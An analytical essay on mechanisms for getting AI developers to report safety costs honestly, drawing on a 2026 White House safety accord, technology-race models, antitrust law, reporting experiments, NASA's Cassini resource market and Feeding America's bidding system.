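AI companies are about to get outside auditors, though not to audit cost reports. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

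The accord itself had no dates. On December 3 the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold the board committee's first review |

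Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company picks its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to displease the company.

None of the published commitments requires a particular amount of safety compute or spending, and none includes disclosing what a company spends. The auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a company with modest controls that work as designed could presumably pass.

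The accord also lacks the other half of the deterrence condition, a penalty for companies that mislead their auditors. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes it as a voluntary scheme that the president called "self-policing". A company that misled its auditor would risk embarrassment, and perhaps stricter laws later.

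The auditors could still become useful to a planner, more for measuring safety than for checking costs. If they found out how well each company's safeguards work, that would be a first step towards counting the units of safety that a subsidy would pay for.

Disclosing spending remains voluntary. An outside auditor could at least check the labels behind Anthropic's safety compute figure against the logs. Anthropic's Amodei has proposed a more intrusive measure, giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman backs the idea. An evaluator who sat with the engineers might well be able to tell whether the month of retraining was necessary, but would also learn almost everything a competitor would like to know.

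### What a rival could learn from a cost report

An honest cost report reveals a lot about a developer's capability and plans. Testing a larger model usually takes more compute, so the cost of the tests gives some indication of the next model's size. A report that measures cost in lost sales shows what the developer expects to earn from a release and roughly when. In Gan's takeoff model, the delay that safety work causes depends on the share of its compute the developer had put into research, so a rival that learned the delay could make a fair guess at that share.

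Whether it is dangerous for rivals to know such things depends on the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and a known maximum. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and every unit of safety takes one unit off its performance in the race. The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance:

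chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. As m grows, a state with even slightly better performance becomes certain to win.

The winner's safety level is the chance that its technology works. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. If it fails, the disaster leaves both with nothing.

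Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states' capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to the state that has them, or public. Making private capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. But if they discover they are close, they cut safety drastically, since a small sacrifice could decide the race.

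Both effects are easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If capabilities are private, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), whatever its rival's capability happens to be. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, the formulas give these risks:

| Capability of the leader and the laggard | Chance of disaster if capabilities are private | Chance of disaster if they are public |
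|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.15 | 37% | 94% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 37% | 0% |

Which effect is larger on average depends on how decisive the race is. In the main numerical illustration, where η is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44, public information is safer until m reaches 6 and riskier above that. As m falls, luck matters more and a leader that can see a close rival gains less by cutting corners, so it quickly becomes more careful. The safest situation is when states don't know their own capabilities, though real developers have at least some idea of theirs.

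Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology iterates on an existing one, which would fit AI if progress keeps coming from larger versions of known systems. If the leading developers are also close to one another, publishing their cost reports could do harm. If one is far ahead, publication might calm the others.

The model applies to cost reports only to the extent that a report reveals capability, because capability is private in the model, while the cost of safety is publicly known and the same for everyone. The model is also limited because the states choose only once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh modeled firms that adjust their speed over time and found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, which is an argument for openness.

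A historical case in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* suggests that publishing unaudited reports can be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union never backed up the claim, but the US Air Force also believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A single case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence for it, but rivals may still respond to false claims in one another's unaudited reports.

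### Costs and competition law

Developers that want to share cost information with each other must also consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harms (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A developer that reports its costs only to a government regulator makes no agreement with a rival, so the law is mainly an obstacle for consortia.

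US agencies treat costs differently from most safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told companies that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if they did it properly. The statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It did not give the same assurance about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Two developers could probably tell each other about a way to trick their models into giving dangerous advice, but it would be much riskier to share what the fix will cost and how long it will delay the next release.

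The agencies also had general guidelines for collaborations between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm, but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation, but only of models they had already released. Felstead speculates that they may have feared attention from regulators if they included unreleased ones. A simpler explanation is that neither wanted a competitor to see its next product. Either way, the evaluation left out the models whose cost information would be most useful to a planner and most revealing to a rival.

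On September 18, 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint cites Amodei's public call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' endorsements of it. The plaintiffs accept that AI may pose safety risks but say the alleged agreement is unlawful anyway. A consortium would invite the same accusation if it assigned each member an amount of safety work, knowing that this would delay some releases.

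### Proposals for an exemption

Existing law offers some protection for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual harm instead of triple that amount. The act's definition of a joint venture includes exchanging research information but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, subject to a time limit and review. Another option is to copy the antitrust exemption that Congress created in 2015 for sharing cybersecurity information.

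A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable. In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Even if Congress passes the Banks-Schiff bill, the subjects it lists do not include safety costs.

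The companies disagree about how much antitrust relief they need. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver to coordinate on safety, and that some, including smaller technology companies, suspect it would entrench the largest developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI has said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

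Current and former antitrust enforcers are unenthusiastic about an exemption. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any AI company that has a concern. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

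If developers could discuss their cost reports before submitting them, they could agree on how much to exaggerate, and the planner could no longer check one report against another.

A consortium could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review*, in which the department explains how it would apply the law to the plan. This seems the most practical route for a defined exchange of cost information. It would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September, though a court might find the department's view persuasive. Ferguson's position may also help. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the FTC chair also helps lead the government task force on AI, and Stan reports that Ferguson attended the December meeting that set the accord's deadlines.

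European law may be stricter about exchanges of information. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing algorithms, that EU authorities can bring a case over a concerted practice or an exchange of information without showing a formal agreement. Developers that sell in both the US and the EU would have to satisfy both sets of rules, so a US exemption would not be enough.

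### Reporting through an intermediary

Developers could instead send their costs to an intermediary that keeps them secret. The intermediary would work out how much safety each developer should produce, or who should build a shared test, and announce only the result.

Recent cases on pricing software show that using a go-between does not by itself make an information exchange lawful. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had used the same software to set room rates. The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software current, nonpublic data. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. Mayer Brown interprets both decisions as depending on whether the software pools competitors' nonpublic information. The Legal 500 reports that in September the Justice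 Department proposed a settlement that would bar a large landlord from using pricing software that relies on other landlords' sensitive data.

A safety intermediary would also pool nonpublic data and use it to recommend what each company should do. But it would aim to increase safety rather than raise rents, and a court applying the rule of reason might give that some weight. Its legal position would be stronger if it used older figures where it could and did not set prices or release dates.

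Encryption could remove the need to trust the intermediary. In a simple version, three developers with costs of 4, 7 and 10 want to know the total. The first adds a secret random number, 50, to its cost and passes on 54. The second adds 7 and passes on 61. The third adds 10 and passes 71 back to the first, which subtracts 50 and announces a total of 21. No developer has seen another's cost, although the first and third could work out the second's by subtracting the 54 the first sent from the 61 the third received. More elaborate methods guard against this, and can also find the lowest bidder or calculate a set of assignments.

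But the result may reveal what the encryption hides. In the auction described in the previous section, the developer with the lower cost builds the test and is paid its rival's bid of 7, so it learns that bid. In the running example, anyone who sees that a developer was assigned 12 units can infer that its θ is 1. When two developers divide 12 units of compute, the one that gets 3 knows that the other got 9. Announcing only totals would reveal less, but there are only about five developers at the frontier, and each can subtract its own figure from a total to narrow down the others' figures considerably. A planner could keep each assignment secret, though competitors would probably see some of its effects when the next models came out.

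Encryption can hide cost reports from rivals, but it doesn't make the reports accurate. A developer can enter a false cost even into a secure calculation, and nobody can question the figure because nobody else sees it. An auditor could check each report before the developer encrypts it, but then at least one outsider would see the figures and the logs behind them.

The choice of auditor affects both the honesty of cost reports and their secrecy. A single firm that audited every developer could compare what each spent on similar safeguards, so it would be much more likely to notice an inflated figure. But it would also hold all of their secrets, which could spread through a leak or an employee who left to join one of the developers. If each developer has its own auditor, as the accord allows, no auditor holds more than one developer's secrets, but none can easily tell whether a month of retraining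 is normal.

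## What experiments and other shared budgets show

The theory assumes that developers will misreport their costs whenever they benefit from doing so. Researchers can test that assumption in a laboratory by assigning participants their true costs and comparing these with the costs they report.

### Do people lie when it pays?

*Truth Be Told* (Cooper and Brandts, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants ran a company whose two divisions had information that its central manager lacked. In some groups each division chose its own type of product, and in others the manager chose for both. Groups earned the most when the manager decided and all three players could chat freely. The divisions almost never lied about what they knew, although models of cheap talk usually predict vague or exaggerated messages. Central control also performed better overall in a related game in *Centralized vs.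 Decentralized Management* (Cooper and Brandts, 2015), contrary to the theory's prediction.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Centralization vs. Decentralization*, instead favours shared authority. Members of a financial network had to settle who owned which claims to income. Every arrangement did badly without communication. With communication, shared authority produced the maximum profit and a single authority did not. The power to decide who owns income may be more tempting to abuse than the power to choose a product, and honest reports help only if the planner wants to use them well.

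Budgeting experiments, which study cost reports directly, often find that many people report honestly even when a lie would earn them more, though it is less clear why. *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward* (2019) describes a game where a manager privately sees the cost of production, chooses their own pay and reports costs to an investor. Some managers report one total and others a breakdown. The first of its two experiments found no evidence that a preference for honesty had any additional effect on what managers took. If managers mainly want to look responsible, as the title suggests, they may be less careful with figures that nobody will examine.

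Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers report less honestly when colleagues who have no part in the report share the gain from padding it. They argue that sharing the gain makes the lie easier to justify. Employees of AI developers may find it similarly easy to justify overstating a safety cost, because they would be doing so on behalf of the whole company. They may also sincerely believe that the company will use the extra compute better than its rivals would.

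The stakes in these games are also tiny compared with a developer's budget, and no lawyers or finance departments review the participants' answers. The experiments make it unwise to assume that every report is a lie, but they don't justify relying on honesty.

### What decision makers do with reports

A planner can also receive good information and use it badly. In *Communication and behavior in organizations*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019) tested Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's model of a company with two divisions.

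The 238 participants were students in Mexico City. In each round, two players each privately saw a random number between −1 and 1. Each wanted a decision close to their own number and close to the other player's decision. In the decentralised version, the players exchanged messages and then made their own decisions. In the centralised version, they sent messages to a third player, who made both decisions and received the average of their payoffs. Messages could only be numbers. Players started with about $15 and lost some of it whenever the decisions were far from the two players' numbers or from each other.

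Evdokimov and Garfagnini also paid players to guess each other's numbers, and the guesses show how much information the players had communicated. The predictions below come from the formulas of Alonso and colleagues and assume that players care only about their own payoff.

| Importance of coordination | Who receives the message | Uncertainty left, predicted | Uncertainty left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
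| Low | Central player | 6% | 18% |
| Low | Other player | 21% | 43% |
| High | Central player | 13% | 40% |
| High | Other player | 16% | 22% |

When coordination mattered little, players told the central player more than they told each other, as the theory predicts. The 40 percent figure is too imprecise to be much evidence about the case where coordination mattered more. Only the 43 percent figure is significantly worse than predicted.

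The larger problem was the poor decisions players made next. These accounted for 94 percent of the difference between their average loss of 1.90 points per round and the 0.51 points lost in the theory's best equilibrium. Central players paid too little attention to coordination. When coordination mattered little, they should have based each division's decision 71 percent on that division's conditions and 29 percent on the other's, but the actual weights were 95 and 5. Players who decided for themselves made the opposite mistake, giving their own conditions a weight of 49 percent when it should have been 75 percent.

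In further sessions with 60 participants, everyone could see all the numbers, and these biases disappeared on average. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that decision makers overreact to whatever they are unsure about. A central player is unsure about the divisions' conditions, while a division is unsure about what the other will do.

If regulators behave the same way, a planner setting common safety tests might give each developer too many exceptions, making the results hard to compare. Free conversation might help, since it worked so well in Cooper and Brandts's experiment, but the two games also differ in other ways.

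### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Outside the laboratory nobody knows the true cost in advance, but a regulator can compare predictions with what firms eventually spend. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) makes this comparison for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, 18 of them US federal. It generally counts a prediction as accurate if the actual figure was within 25 percent of it.

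| What the agency predicted | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

These predictions come from the agencies, so they aren't a direct test of whether firms lie. But agencies get most of their data from the industries they regulate. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of water pollution rules from the 1970s in which the affected industries submitted most of the comments. Between the first draft and the final rules, the limits became looser and the cost estimates rose. They also cite a 1980 comparison by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which found that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tended to overestimate firms' capital costs and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. One would expect larger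 overestimates from firms that want a lighter requirement, but the comparison relied on crude data for whole sectors.

Many of the errors were innocent, because firms found cheaper methods once they had to comply. Early industry estimates put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits were selling for about $150 when Harrington and colleagues wrote. Equipment for cleaning exhaust gases had worked better than expected, and power plants had found that they could burn much more low-sulphur coal in old boilers. In another case, officials set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle after estimating that it would mean destroying at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted and only three cows had to be destroyed.

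This makes it risky to punish developers whose predictions turn out to be too high. A developer that exaggerated its costs and an honest one that later discovered a cheaper technique would both have predicted high spending and then spent little. Such discoveries are probably common in AI, where methods change quickly. Heavy penalties might also discourage developers from looking for savings.

Firms can also spend less than predicted because they do less than the rule requires. After the US workplace safety agency issued a standard for coke ovens in 1976, spending fell far short of the prediction, mainly because many firms didn't fully comply. A planner that looked only at spending couldn't tell whether a developer had exaggerated its costs, found a better method or skipped some of the work. It would have to measure safety to tell skipped work from the other two.

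Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as fees or tradable permits, and the agencies overestimated costs for at least seven of them. Such rules let firms choose their own methods and keep what they save, so cheaper options are more likely to be found. By contrast, across its rules, the EPA underestimated unit costs about as often as it overestimated them. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that economists do most of these studies and have a stake in how incentive-based rules perform, so the sample may make incentives look better than they are.

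Governments still don't make this comparison routinely, according to *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021). A planner for AI safety could record each developer's cost predictions from the start and compare them with actual costs. A single wrong prediction would prove little, but a developer whose costs were always far below its predictions, while its competitors' were not, would deserve a closer look.

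### How instrument teams shared a spacecraft

The instrument teams on NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn had to share money and the spacecraft's limited mass, power and data capacity. There were few teams, and they knew far more than the managers about what their instruments needed. *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (Matson, 2010) reports that for about half a dozen instruments, all of the world's experts were already on the teams, so the managers couldn't get independent advice.

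Normally, one manager holds the reserves and decides who gets more. Wessen and Porter (2013) report in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* that teams respond by asking for more than they need, because they expect to get less than they ask for. Teams also appeal decisions, since they lose little by doing so. Matson, the mission's project scientist, adds that teams are wise to hide anything they haven't used, in case the manager takes it back.

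Cassini's managers instead gave the reserves, about 15 percent of the instruments' resources, to the teams at the start. They promised that any instrument delivered on time and within its limits would fly. The teams could then trade resources, so one team might give mass to a second, which gave money to a third, which gave power to the first. A team that didn't need all of its money in one year could lend the rest to another team at interest. A broker and a computer system helped teams find trading partners, and three senior managers could veto a trade.

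Wessen and Porter report that costs stayed within 1 percent of the initial estimates and that the instruments were 7 percent lighter than first proposed. All 18 instruments on the mission's two spacecraft flew. Cassini had no conventionally managed counterpart for comparison, and these accounts come from people with a stake in the method. But another NASA project, the EOS AM-1 satellite, also used trading and received all its instruments on time. Earlier proposals to use markets for the space station and for time on NASA's antennas were not adopted because people feared the consequences if the market failed.

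Cassini's approach to commitment seems the most useful part for AI. Each team already owned its mass, so it could reveal that it had some to spare and get an offer rather than a cut. A consortium could do the same with a shared budget by giving each developer a fixed allotment of compute and of time with outside experts, then letting developers trade. Their trades would reveal something about costs without anyone having to report them. This would work less well if a developer expected the consortium to reduce next year's allotment after it sold part of this year's.

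### How food banks bid with artificial money

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue. That food bank had four to six hours to accept, and lost its place even if it refused. The system gave every food bank about the same amount and mix of food relative to local poverty. But Feeding America didn't know what food banks already had from other donors, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, whose warehouse was already full of them.

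*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the replacement, which Prendergast helped to design. Food banks receive an artificial currency called shares, and those in poorer areas receive more. Twice each weekday they submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder pays its bid. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day. Shares can't buy anything else, so a food bank gains no advantage from having rich donors.

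The bids revealed preferences that Feeding America had not guessed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Food banks that were well supplied with staples bought small amounts of expensive food, while the others bought large amounts of cheap food. Prendergast thinks offering everyone the same had probably been close to the best Feeding America could do with the information it had. Similarly, a uniform rule can be the best choice for a planner that doesn't know developers' costs.

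Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Food donations also rose by over 100 million pounds. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, uses bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate outcomes under the old queue, and estimates that the new system is as good as having 32.7 percent more food and leaves about 88 percent of food banks better off. The two estimates measure different things and depend on modelling, but both show a large gain. Food banks were still using the system in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

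Altmann attributes 36 percent of the gain to bidding, which lets food banks show how much they want a particular load, and 48 percent to offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. A planner that divides compute could get some of the second benefit without bidding by announcing a whole quarter's supply at once, so that developers could plan around it.

### Artificial money for compute

A planner could divide compute in a similar way. Suppose two developers share 12 units of compute a month for safety work, and each wants to produce as much safety as it can. Over two months, each has one low-cost month (θ = 1) and one high-cost month (θ = 3), and it alone knows which of its months is which. The planner gives each developer one token to use in either month. If only one developer uses its token in a given month, it gets 9 units and the other gets 3. If both or neither do, they get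 6 each.

| When the developer spends its token | Its safety if the rival picks the same month | Its safety if the rival picks the other month |
|---|---|---|
| In its cheap month | 5.46 | 5.66 |
| In its expensive month | 5.46 | 4.90 |

A developer does better by spending its token in its cheap month, whatever its rival does. For example, if the rival spends its token in that month, the developer gets 5.46 by doing the same and 4.90 by waiting. The planner therefore learns when each developer's costs are low without paying for the information or checking it. A single division of compute can't achieve this, because a developer would always ask for more. With a token, asking for more in one month means giving up the chance to do so in the next.

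The token shows when each developer can use compute best, but it doesn't show which of them can use it better. If one developer had low costs in both months and the other had high costs in both, each would still receive 12 units over the two months, while the planner would want to give 18 to the low-cost developer and 6 to the other. The planner could correct this by giving the low-cost developer more tokens, but only if it knew which developer that was.

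Food banks partly avoid this difficulty. Much of their gain comes from temporary differences, such as one food bank having a full refrigerator. When differences last, the best-supplied food banks leave some of their shares unspent, which lowers prices for the others. An AI developer would be unlikely to leave compute unclaimed, because it could put any compute it didn't need for safety work to other uses.

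That also weakens the assumption that developers want the compute for safety. If a developer can move its own safety work onto the shared chips, it may spend its token just before a product launch to free its other chips when they are most valuable. Users of shared computers have played similar tricks. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80 percent of the time, and some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. A cloud provider set separate quotas for two kinds of task, and users who ran short of one quota disguised their tasks as the other kind. A developer could similarly disguise capability research as safety work.

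Prendergast gives two reasons why the food banks' currency works. Food arrives constantly, so a food bank that loses today can expect another chance soon, and food banks expect to take part indefinitely, so they have reason to save. New chips would probably arrive steadily enough to meet the first condition. But a developer that thinks the race will be over in two years has little reason to save tokens for the third year, and one that expects to be ahead for only a few months has even less. Cassini's market also had a fixed end, the launch, but its teams mostly traded resources they could use straight away.

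### Few players, rivals and outsiders

There are few AI developers, they compete with each other, and much of the harm from their mistakes would fall on other people. None of the cases above combines all three features.

| Case | Number of participants | Rivalry | Who suffers if the allocation is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory companies | Two or three players | Conflicting interests within a group | The players |
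| Cassini | 18 instruments | Competition for resources, but a promised place for each | The teams and the mission |
| Food banks | About 210 | Little | The people who rely on the food |
| Environmental and workplace rules | Often a whole industry | Ordinary business competition | Workers and the public |

The small number of developers is probably the least serious difficulty. Cassini's market worked with few participants, partly because a broker could arrange exchanges among several of them. Five developers could rig an auction more easily than 210 food banks could, but if they bid with artificial money, the planner would lose no revenue. Collusion would more likely hurt a smaller developer that the others left out.

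Rivalry matters more, though it doesn't necessarily prevent trade. Suppose some spare compute is worth 2 to its owner and 5 to a rival, and selling it would also move customers worth 2 from the owner to the rival. The owner now wants at least 4, but the rival will pay up to 7, so they can still agree. Trade can misallocate the compute if the rival would also take customers worth 2 from a third developer. The rival would then pay up to 5 even if the compute were worth only 1 to it directly, and the owner would sell it to a developer with less use for it.

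Food banks and instrument teams have no such reason to buy. A food bank gains nothing when another runs short, and every Cassini team was guaranteed a place on the spacecraft, so one team's success didn't threaten another's. The guarantee even made it sensible for a team with plenty of reserves to give some away, since this could help another team avoid trouble that would later affect the giver's own instrument. An AI consortium can't guarantee every member a place in the market.

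Harm to outsiders is the most serious difference. Food banks bid on behalf of the people they feed, so a load that goes to the highest bidder usually goes where it does the most good. Suppose two AI developers are trading a week with government weapons experts. The week is worth 5 to the first, which wants to reassure its customers, and 2 to the second, whose model is much more dangerous to the public. The first developer will get the experts, and both developers will gain from the trade. Cassini's managers could have vetoed a bad exchange, and a planner for AI could keep the same power. But to use it well, the planner would have to know which model was more dangerous, and it couldn't learn that from the bids or the trades.
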